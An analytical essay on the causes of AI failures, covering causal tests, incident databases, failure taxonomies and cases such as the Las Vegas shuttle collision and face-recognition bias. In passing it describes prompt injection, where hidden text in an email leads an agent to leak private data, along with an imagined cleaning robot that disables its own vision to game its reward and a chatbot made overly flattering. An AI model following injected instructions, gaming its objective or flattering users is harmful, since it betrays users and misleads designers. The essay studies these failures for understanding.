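# Why Well-Known AI Systems Failed: Biased Training Data, Flawed Objectives and Weak Design Processes

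## What an AI failure is and how a cause is assigned

An AI failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does not do what its makers built or offered it to do. Examples include a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort job applicants, match faces, rank patients and answer the public, and some of the failures have become famous. People tend to offer explanations within days, such as that the data were biased, the system pursued the wrong goal, or nobody tested it properly. Judging such an explanation requires knowing something about how these systems come to behave as they do, and being careful about what it means to call something the cause.

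### How an AI system is made

Most of these systems learn from examples. An invented case is a car-park barrier that should stay up while anyone is underneath it. The engineers collect 10,000 photographs of the space under the barrier and mark each one "clear" or "occupied". The photographs are the training data, the examples the model learns from. Each mark is a label, the recorded answer the model has to predict. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a photograph and outputs a probability that the space is clear.

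Training means adjusting those numbers. The engineers choose an objective, the quantity that training should increase or reduce, and a program then changes the parameters in small steps that improve it. A common objective for this kind of task is a penalty of −ln(p) for each photograph, where p is the probability the model gave the right label. The penalty is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Training reduces only the average penalty over all the photographs. If only ten of the 10,000 photographs show a cyclist, the model can get all ten wrong and still be right 99.9% of the time. Engineers who think a missed cyclist is worse than a barrier left up for no reason have to build that into the data or the objective.

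Engineers then test the model, normally on photographs they kept out of training, because a model can score well on familiar pictures by memorising them. A good score is evidence that the model will work on similar photographs, but much weaker evidence that it will work in snow or on a street with more bicycles. This problem is known as distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use.

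On its own, the model only produces numbers. The company connects it to a camera and a motor and picks a threshold, perhaps 95% certainty that the space is clear, above which the arm comes down. Before selling the barrier, the company may also add a pressure strip that stops the arm on contact and an attendant with a stop button.

Developers make chatbots in much the same way, but on a vastly larger scale. The model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, so the text itself provides the labels. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its replies. A chatbot also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives it before any user writes to it, and scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between the model, the user and outside tools. Failures can also start in the prompt or the scaffolding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal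 and Chan, 2025), a study of systems that carry out tasks by themselves, gives the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because it never receives all the error messages.

### Failure, harm, misuse and attack

Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If the barrier starts to descend on a cyclist and the pressure strip stops it, the model has failed but nobody is hurt. If a police force uses face recognition to correctly identify a protester it wants to intimidate, the system has helped to harm someone without failing. The definition excludes this kind of misuse, in which a person uses a working system for a bad purpose. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) similarly excludes hackers and malicious users and covers only flaws in how people conceive, design and deploy a system.

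Attacks are harder to exclude. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them, perhaps sending private information to a stranger. Ezell and colleagues attribute this both to the malicious text and to a developer who did not filter the agent's inputs well enough. That seems right, because a product that its maker offers as safe for handling email has failed if an attacker can take it over with one email.

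An ordinary software bug is a place where the code departs from what the programmer meant, and somebody can usually find the line and correct it. The barrier's software may have no such line. Its code may run exactly as written while the mistake about cyclists lies somewhere in the parameters, and fixing that takes new data, a different objective or more training. But the definition covers the whole system, so an ordinary bug in the code around a chatbot's model still counts as an AI failure if the chatbot then does the wrong thing.

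### A hard case: the Boeing 737 MAX

Banerjee and Chanda's examples of AI failures include the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 five months later. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners with the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to be meeting the air at an angle steep enough to risk a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure this angle. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down while the pilots struggled against it.

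MCAS, software meant to guard against stalls, failed by forcing down an aeroplane that was not stalling. Banerjee and Chanda call it AI because they define the field broadly, as machines that carry out tasks requiring reasoning, planning or perception, or that move objects. A good deal of automation fits that definition. But engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand, so it had no training data to be biased and no training objective to be wrong. The case therefore can't count as evidence for or against the idea that biased data or flawed objectives make learned systems fail, and "failure of automation" is a better label for it. It is still useful in a discussion of causes because several official bodies investigated it at length and emphasised different ones.

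### A hard case: the outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365 email failed for millions of people. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and over the following days outages hit JPMorgan Chase and other banks, Apple, and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for security flaws that AI models had found, citing a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team. Patching did increase sharply. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year before, and according to Forlini, Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching.

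Even if the account is correct, it does not describe an AI failure, because the AI tools were meant to find flaws and did. It would be an AI failure if a vendor had sold a tool to judge which fixes were safe to install, and the tool had recommended one that brought down a bank. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the AI "may not know what else breaks when you fix it", and that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it would affect. Shah was speaking generally and did not identify a tool that had caused such a failure.

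Several of the outages have no established link to AI. Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an internal update, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The FAA blamed a router. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, described separate outages arising from maintenance and technical changes, while Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". The full headline of Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) omits this uncertainty and says that AI "caused the massive outages". The article itself describes a less direct cause, in which organisations overwhelmed their own systems with updates meant to keep out AI-assisted hackers.

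### The counterfactual test

The usual way to check a proposed cause is to ask a counterfactual question: would the failure have happened without it? Suppose the same barrier comes down on a cyclist one evening. An inquiry finds that the training photographs contained hardly any bicycles, so the model gave a 97% probability that the space was clear. It also finds that a technician had unplugged the pressure strip for repair that morning and that the attendant was looking at a phone.

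The arm would probably have stayed up if the data had included more bicycles. It would have stopped on contact if the strip had been connected, and the attendant would have pressed the button if he or she had been watching. Each factor passes the test because the injury required all three together, and when an outcome requires several conditions, removing any one of them prevents it. The test therefore cannot identify one of the three as the real cause or divide the blame into shares. Many things that nobody would call a cause also pass, such as the cyclist's choice of that street.

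The test sometimes excludes real causes. Suppose the motor also had an electrical fault that would have dropped the arm at the same moment, whatever the model's output. Fixing only the data or only the fault would not have saved the cyclist, so neither passes the test, although together they plainly did the damage. In a complicated system, an engineer can easily correct one, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that it was not a cause.

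The test is also hard to apply in practice, because it concerns events that never took place. A model's developer can come close to running it by retraining the model with more bicycles in the training data, feeding in the same photograph and looking at the output. People outside the company normally cannot do this, and nobody can repeat the attendant's evening with one thing changed.

Investigators use several terms for causes that pass the counterfactual test. The immediate cause is the last link before the failure, here the model's wrong output. A contributing factor is a condition that made the failure possible or more likely but was not enough to produce it alone. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the definition used by Indonesia's accident investigators, which covers anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe.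 This definition is looser than the counterfactual test, since the accident could still have happened without the factor. The investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor. One of them, Nurcahyo Utomo, came closer to the strict test when he said, as Arkansas Online (2019) reported, that if any one of the nine had been missing that day, the accident "may not have happened".

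A root cause is supposed to be the factor furthest back whose correction would prevent this failure and others like it, but chains of causes have no natural beginning. The photographs included few bicycles because the company took them in winter, and it took them in winter because it had promised a spring launch, which had causes of its own.

Several factors pass the counterfactual test in Microsoft's outage. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, describes a defect that arrived with a July update to the company's gateway servers, which receive incoming email traffic, and lay dormant for more than three months. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams messaging service onto the email gateways, and peak North American demand. The company adds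 that these conditions would not have caused a disruption without the defect. However, the defect had caused no such disruption for three months without the conditions. Microsoft puts the defect first because the conditions lay "within normal operating parameters". That reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about how servers ought to cope and does not come from the counterfactual test. Someone with another purpose might point to the load tests, which Microsoft had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect did less damage.

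### Where the search stops

People explained the FAA's ground stop differently depending on where they stopped tracing its causes. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports three explanations. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre-optic line, which set off a flood of messages across the network. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to change its software. President Trump said the main problem was an "ancient" air traffic control system, which his administration was seeking $50 billion to replace.

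All three explanations can be true, because they can describe different links in one chain of causes. Each speaker stopped at a link that was convenient for him or his organisation. That is a reason to look further along the chain, but it doesn't suggest that any of them was wrong.

Investigators with less at stake also stop at different causes. They may reach the limit of their evidence or legal powers, or find a cause that their readers can change. The Indonesian committee investigating the Lion Air crash judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and noted that the flight manual and crew training omitted it, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. It also criticised assumptions about the crew. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed FAA guidance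 that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Majority staff in the US Congress put more weight on management and the regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes them on "a lack of transparency" at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee oversees the FAA, so its staff could be expected to examine the regulator's role.

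Knowing the outcome also distorts the search for a cause. People who know how something turned out judge it to have been more foreseeable than people who don't, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Technicians had tried and failed to install the Arkansas router on 21 October, and when they came back on 13 November they had trouble configuring it before they forced it through. Both seem like warnings in hindsight, but L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. If hundreds of those upgrades also began with a failed attempt, the October failure predicted very little. To judge a warning sign, investigators need to know how often signs like it lead to disaster, but an investigation that starts from the disaster can only show that the sign came before it.

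Banerjee and Chanda make a similar mistake about MCAS. They cannot understand why no reliability engineer objected to the single sensor, so they infer that Boeing's teams worked in isolation. They call the idea that Boeing was saving money or time "far-fetched" because of the company's engineering heritage. Both inferences are conjecture, unsupported by evidence from inside Boeing. Congressional staff spent 18 months on the case, and their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), has a section headed "Competitive Pressure".

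### Who gives the account

The people who write accounts of AI failures have very unequal access to the evidence. A post-mortem is an account of a failure and its causes, often published by the responsible organisation. It usually draws on the best evidence but comes from the party with the most to lose.

| Kind of account | Evidence its authors can reach | Interests and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company post-mortem | Logs, code, training data, staff | The company chooses what to publish, and may face lawsuits or lose customers |
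| Accident investigation | Physical evidence, records and interviews, often under legal powers | Aims at prevention; may rely on the manufacturer for technical help |
| Court case | Documents and testimony that the parties must disclose | Lawyers argue for a side; the court decides liability and can stop there; a settlement may end the inquiry |
| Journalism | Interviews, leaks, public documents | Deadlines, and a preference for a clear culprit |
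| Outside audit | The system's outputs on inputs that the auditors choose | Can show a pattern of errors more easily than the reason for it |

Even a company's own explanation of a failure can change. In its preliminary report, Microsoft said that an unrelated issue the day before had taken nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of service. In the final version, five days later, it attributed the shortage to planned maintenance. Both explanations may describe the same event, but they give customers rather different impressions of it.

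Even full access to a learned system does not guarantee that investigators can find the cause of a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious to OpenAI itself, which could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to produce the flattery. Outsiders have far less information. To trace the cause of an incident involving an AI agent, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools it used. Public reports rarely provide these.

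### Incident databases

Much of what outsiders know about AI failures as a group comes from incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI failures and harms, drawn mostly from news coverage. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that both accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard of submitters to encourage more reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third collection by monitoring reputable news media.

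An event therefore becomes a database entry only after several steps. Somebody must notice that something went wrong and connect it with an AI system. Usually a journalist must then find it worth a story. Finally, somebody must submit it, and it must fit the database's definition. A chatbot that insults a customer can meet all these conditions in an afternoon, but a scoring system that turns down slightly too many loan applicants from one district may go undetected, because no single applicant can see the pattern. The people who run a system also miss problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

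Which events count as AI failures depends on the definition used. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". An allegation is enough, and the system need not have failed, so the definition covers misuse and arguably the bank outages of November 2026. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes any failure that a company keeps secret. The European Union's AI Act is narrower than either because it limits a "serious incident" to harm that has happened, which excludes near misses.

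The people who keep and study these records also have not settled what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a recurring failure once or many times, and how to count a single model that does harm in many separate deployments.

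## The argument that failures begin in data, objectives and design

Researchers have sorted the failures in collections like these, and in lists of their own, by cause. Most of the causes they name are decisions by the system's builders, such as which examples to train it on, what to reward and how long to test. Their work supports a general argument that well-known AI failures begin in data, objectives and design, long before anything visibly goes wrong. The argument is spread over several texts, which agree on less than they seem to.

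### The main texts

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) contains one of the early lists of AI failures, a timeline from 1959 to 2016. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his co-author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spellchecker. The paper divides the failures into mistakes of learning and mistakes of performance. In a mistake of learning, the system learns something that merely correlates with what its designers wanted. The paper's example is an often-told and possibly apocryphal story about a program that was meant to recognise tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs. A mistake of performance happens later, when the system is in use. The timeline includes even minor failures, such as a champion-level Go program losing a single game.

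*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classifies accidents by where in the design process they originate. The designer may choose the wrong objective, or may know the right one but lack the resources to check it often. Or the objective may be right while the training data are poor or the model is too simple. In the paper's running example, an imaginary office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, and more training would only make it better at this. Amodei and colleagues say that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot that learned to clean offices and uses the same methods on a factory floor may fail even with a good objective, and in that case better data would help.

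This helps to tell a flawed objective from flawed data, but an imaginary robot isn't evidence that real failures arose in either way. Amodei and colleagues also define accidents as harmful behaviour that may emerge from "poor design", so much of the conclusion follows from the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of their problems to real cases and looked for what such frameworks leave out.

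Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, classify each failure on four dimensions: its consequences, the degree of human intention behind it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of development at which it entered. The levels of intention are accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. They call a failure negligent rather than accidental if somebody could reasonably have foreseen it. The stages run from concept through design, development and testing to operation and decommissioning.

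*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) presents a more elaborate scheme than *AI Failures*, which the same two researchers published in 2020. It lists 28 factors, of which eleven concern a system's input, eight its processing and nine its output. Each factor is either an omission, meaning that somebody failed to do something necessary, or a commission, meaning that somebody did something wrong. Chanda and Banerjee roughly equate omissions with design flaws and commissions with implementation flaws, though they admit that the categories overlap. They consider processing errors only after ruling out input errors, and output errors only after ruling out both, so an event that fits both input and a later stage counts as an input error.

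Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, started from more than 800 entries in the AIAAIC repository and kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted them into four groups:

- impossible tasks;
- engineering failures, which include poor design, poor implementation and missing safety features;
- failures that appear after deployment, for instance because conditions change or somebody attacks the system;
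- failures of communication, such as a vendor's exaggerated claims.

They write that failures can "often be traced" to specific decisions in development. This is about as direct a statement of the general argument as the literature contains, although some of their own cases fit it badly. The start-up ScaleFactor sold software that it said could do a small business's accounts, but dozens of accountants did most of the work. Customers received books full of errors, but the main fault was the false sales claim.

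### Four premises

Put together, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. The events were failures of the system, and not misuse of a system that worked.
2. An identifiable choice about data, the objective, design or testing came before the failure.
3. A different choice would have prevented the failure or made it less likely.
4. The different choice was available at the time, and somebody could have foreseen the need for it.

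If all four hold for a case, a choice made during development contributed to the failure, but it may not have been the only factor or the most important one.

The argument assumes that the systems failed and were not misused. Evidence against this premise would be that somebody deliberately used the system to do harm, or that it did what its makers built it to do. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and found some malicious intent in eight, which is good support for the premise within that database. Two of the other collections can't test it because they exclude misuse: Yampolskiy and Spellchecker left out hacking and other intentional causes, and Raji and colleagues kept only failures of the technology. Scott and Yampolskiy include deliberate misuse, such as hackers making hire scooters display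 obscene messages, but don't count how often it occurs.

Some events are also hard to classify as accidental or intentional. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker include Tay in a list that excludes intentional causes, and Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as accidental. But Chanda and Banerjee put it under a heading for systems whose ability to learn from people "gets misused", and Williams and Yampolskiy count cases in which users made bots produce hate speech as malicious. Yampolskiy co-wrote three of these four papers.

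The argument assumes that a failure can be traced to an identifiable choice. An inquiry with full access might instead find that a part simply broke, or that no particular decision led to the failure. OpenAI came close to the second finding when it could attribute the flattering version of GPT-4o only to a combination of changes. More often, outsiders cannot see the choice and have to guess. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, had experts label 41 incidents with the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. The experts marked 49% of the labels as "known" and 51% as "potential". Because a system's goal is nearly always known, the labels for technology and causes must be less certain than the overall figure suggests.

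Chanda and Banerjee also often call a cause "probable". One of their explanations for why Amazon's Rekognition face-matching software makes more errors on darker-skinned people is that shadows are harder to distinguish on darker skin. They quote this from a reader's comment under an online article, and they describe the comment as speculation.

The premise that a different choice would have led to a different outcome would be weaker if a developer made that choice and the failure came back. After Tay, Microsoft released a second chatbot, Zo, with safeguards, and Chanda and Banerjee report that it also picked up bad habits. The safeguards may have made such failures rarer, so this doesn't refute the premise, but it does suggest that the obvious remedy was not enough. A remedy can also replace one failure with another. A driverless car that ignores doubtful obstacles may hit a person, but one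 that brakes for every possible obstacle gives a jerky ride and may surprise the driver behind.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's best-known generalisation, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", predicts only that some failure will happen eventually. It also seems to count against the premise, but a particular accident may have been avoidable even if some accidents are inevitable in complex systems.

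This premise would be weaker if nobody had met the kind of failure before or if the remedy needed data or technology that did not yet exist, and stronger if somebody had ignored a warning. Raji and colleagues describe a case of an ignored warning, in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid others to sit English exams for them in the UK. The software classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. A figure that high was a reason to doubt the software, but the Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence.

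Other famous cases are less clear. Scott and Yampolskiy code Tay as accidental, along with a group of cases that includes Amazon's tool for rating job applicants and COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. By their own definition, nobody could reasonably have foreseen these failures, so the argument fails for some of the examples its proponents favour. Yet they code Rekognition's false matches as negligent. They concede "an unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in the codes for intention and preventability, the two that bear most directly on whether anyone could have foreseen or prevented a failure. Each code follows a description of about a sentence, which is too little to settle that question without documents from before the release.

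### The Las Vegas shuttle

On 8 November 2017 a driverless shuttle bus carried its first paying-nothing passengers around a 0.6-mile loop in downtown Las Vegas.

The French company Navya built the shuttle, and the transport operator Keolis ran it with an attendant on board. That same day, a delivery truck reversed into it at low speed, hurting nobody. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event from video, the manufacturer's incident report and interviews.

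According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 and stopped about 3 metres away, its programmed stopping distance for any obstacle. The truck driver had seen the shuttle, assumed that it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, and turned to watch a pedestrian in the alley. As the truck kept coming, the attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. He needed a hand-held controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle, but it was in a storage compartment. The truck's front tyre struck the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped.

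Chanda and Banerjee classify the collision as an input omission, because the developers had not prepared the shuttle for a long vehicle in reverse. They say a better design would have stopped sooner and sounded the horn. But they define an input omission as one in which the system's logic and its range of actions are adequate. The shuttle had tracked the truck continuously, so it had the information it needed. It lacked a larger margin and a usable horn, which sounds more like a problem of processing or output.

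In their 2020 paper, Banerjee and Chanda had called the same event an omission in design. They reclassified other events between the two versions as well. In 2016 the robot Sophia's creator asked whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it answered, "OK. I will destroy humans." In 2020 they used this to illustrate failures of moral judgement, which more data or better design would not cure. In 2022 they called it an ordinary omission in processing that "a more alert algorithm" would have avoided. They quote the same exchange both times, so the change came from the categories.

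In Raji and colleagues' taxonomy, the shuttle's failure fits best under missing safety features, a category for errors that engineers cannot fully prevent but could stop from doing harm. One of their examples is a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could switch off with a wave of the hand. Its sensor could mistake other movements for a wave, and the detector had no safeguard against that. Even if the shuttle's developers had overlooked reversing trucks entirely, a horn within the attendant's reach might have prevented the collision. On Chanda and Banerjee's diagnosis, the remedy is to test more scenarios, which they propose to find by having other AI systems search traffic footage. If the problem was a missing safety feature, the remedy is to keep the controller within the attendant's reach instead of in the cupboard.

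The NTSB found that the accident's probable cause was the truck driver's backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It named the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control as a contributing factor. Chanda and Banerjee's scheme could hardly have made the truck driver the main cause, because all 28 of its factors are errors in an AI system, whereas the NTSB investigates everybody on the road. The NTSB's finding deserves more weight on what happened, since Chanda and Banerjee relied on a press article, but its choice of a main cause also reflects its task, which is to prevent accidents and not to assign blame.

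The AI Incident Database's page on *Incident 23* shows how the choice of scheme affects the diagnosis. Under a scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the problem is labelled "Robustness", meaning that the system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. Under an MIT scheme, a machine labelled the main cause "Human". City officials denied that the shuttle had failed at all, saying in a post quoted by Fortune (2017) that it "did what it was supposed to do". The shuttle did follow its 3-metre rule, but it is less clear that it did what a bus should do when its operators have offered it as ready for live traffic.

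The four premises fit this case reasonably well. Nobody misused the shuttle, and the controller's storage looks like a deliberate decision rather than an individual's lapse. The attendant said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched company policy at the time. Keolis had also recognised beforehand that attendants might need to take control. When it applied to import the shuttle, it told federal regulators that attendants would be in a position to do so. After the collision, it told attendants to keep the controller at hand.

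The stopping distance is more debatable. Chanda and Banerjee say it is unrealistic to expect developers to think of most unusual road situations, which weakens the argument that they should have foreseen this one. But this situation was not very unusual. The driver made deliveries on that route two or three times a week and described backing into the alley as normal procedure, although the police cited him for it because the alley was one-way. Keolis had tested the shuttle for three weeks before the launch. A developer who asked local delivery drivers how they used the street could have learned about the manoeuvre.

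So the premises can hold even when investigators find that the driver of another vehicle was the main cause. The collision supports the conclusion that design choices contribute to AI failures, but not the stronger claim that failures originate in those choices.

### Impossible tasks

Some systems fail because their task is impossible. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when the data has no plausible connection to what the model should predict. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on a system that they said could infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is the biased way society defines criminality.

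Training such a model requires a label for every face, and the available labels are records such as arrests and convictions, which depend partly on whom the police stop and whom the courts convict. A million more photographs might improve the model's predictions of who gets convicted, but the model would still not measure who is inclined to commit crimes. Testing it against the same records would not reveal the difference.

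Other tasks are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this group. Crime has a fairly fixed definition, but nobody has an accurate record of when and where all crimes occur. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police records partly reflect where officers go. Practical impossibility can depend on the developer. IBM's attempts to support cancer treatment ran into fragmented American health records, but a developer with better records might have managed the task. In one instance, IBM used synthetic patients instead of real ones, which led to "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

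These cases are a serious problem for the view that better data or engineering would have prevented most failures. If the task is impossible, improving the data, correcting the objective and testing for longer will not make the system work. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may also need evidence of more ordinary failures.

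The natural reply is that choosing to build such a system is itself a design decision. Raji and colleagues count problem formulation among the choices engineers make, and Scott and Yampolskiy include a "concept" stage specifically to ask whether the project was a good idea. Chanda and Banerjee likewise question whether it is wise to try to predict job performance from an applicant's CV. On this view, the alternative was to build something else or not to build anything.

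Without some restriction, though, the reply makes the argument too easy to satisfy. Not building a system prevents every failure it could have had, so every failure would follow an identifiable choice that, made differently, would have prevented it. No evidence could then count against either premise. The cyclist's choice of street passed the counterfactual test just as trivially. Scott and Yampolskiy apply their concept stage even to Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre, while acknowledging that the software has exactly its intended effect. One can condemn that software without calling it an AI failure.

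The premise about foresight suggests a narrower reply, in which a decision to build counts as a cause only if the people who made it had good evidence beforehand that the task could not be done, or skipped a reasonable check that would have told them so. The decision to build systems that infer criminality from faces meets this condition, because scholars had discredited the reading of character from facial features long before 2020. Cancelling the Las Vegas shuttle would certainly have prevented its collision, but the decision to run it does not meet the condition, because there was no comparable evidence that a slow bus could not follow a mapped loop of right turns. The shuttle went on to carry 32,827 riders over the following year. The decision to lock away its controller still counts as a cause of the collision.

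## Training data that leaves people out

Biased data is probably the most familiar explanation for AI failures, and its simplest form is data that leaves people out. Training or test data is unrepresentative when some groups or situations are rarer in it than they are where people use the system. The same photographs can therefore be representative for a system used in Helsinki but not for one used in Lagos. Even representative data can contain too few examples of a small group. If a group makes up 2% of a city's residents, a perfectly representative sample of 5,000 faces includes only 100 from that group, which may not be enough for a system to learn from. Historical bias is a different problem, in which the records are accurate but the world they describe was unfair.

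### How scarce examples become errors

Face recognition is the best-studied case. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template, and the software compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person score high and photographs of different people score low.

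Suppose 95% of the training photographs show people from group A and 5% show people from group B. The average penalty is then 0.95 times A's penalty plus 0.05 times B's. A change that lowers B's penalty by 0.19 and raises A's by 0.01 leaves the average unchanged, since 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95 × 0.01. Training therefore favours a change that helps B and hurts A only if B's penalty falls by more than 19 times as much as A's rises. A very large network may be able to fit both groups without this trade-off, but it can do so by memorising the few B faces in the training data, which helps little with other B faces.

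A face recognition network trained mostly on faces from group A learns to measure the features that distinguish those faces from one another. If faces from group B differ from each other in other ways, the network produces similar templates (numerical descriptions) for them, and two strangers from group B get a higher similarity score than two strangers from group A. The company normally sets one match threshold for everybody, so the software wrongly matches more pairs of strangers from group B. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit, and its *FRTE Demographics* page names under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of such shifted scores. The page attributes false negatives, in which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, much more to photography, for instance to cameras that underexpose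 dark skin.

Unrepresentative test data can then hide the problem. If 90% of the test photographs come from a group with a 1% error rate and 10% from a group with a 20% error rate, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A buyer who sees only that figure will think the system is right 97% of the time, although it is wrong for one in five people in the smaller group. The system looks even better if the smaller group supplies fewer of the test photographs. At 2%, the overall error rate falls to about 1.4%.

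### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found a hidden error of this kind in commercial software. In IJB-A and Adience, two photograph collections that researchers used as standard tests, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and classified each person's skin with a scale that dermatologists use. They then used the portraits to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face male or female.

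Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By then all three companies had released new versions.

| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
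| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Tests on the older collections would have missed much of this. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection but only 4.4% of IJB-A. IBM's overall error rate on the new collection was about 12%. With the same error rates for each combination of sex and skin type, it would have been about 5% on IJB-A.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from outside, so they could measure the gap but not establish that the companies' training data had caused it. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Face++ made errors on only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men.

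The follow-up study is better evidence about causes, though it still does not isolate the effect of the data. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training and test data and improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. The speed of the improvement does show that Microsoft could have built a better product earlier. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. Amazon objected that results from software for guessing a person's sex are not evidence about the accuracy of software for matching faces. The objection is fair because the tasks differ, so tests of face matching should be considered separately.

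### Google Photos

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "Gorillas". Google apologised, and Yonatan Zunger, one of its senior engineers, promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and more care over words that could offend when applied to people.

In response, Google immediately removed the label. In 2018, Tom Simonite of *Wired* tested Google Photos with tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, even when the collection contained those animals. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* found in 2023 that the service still could not find gorillas. Two former Google employees told them that the company had used too few photographs of Black people in training.

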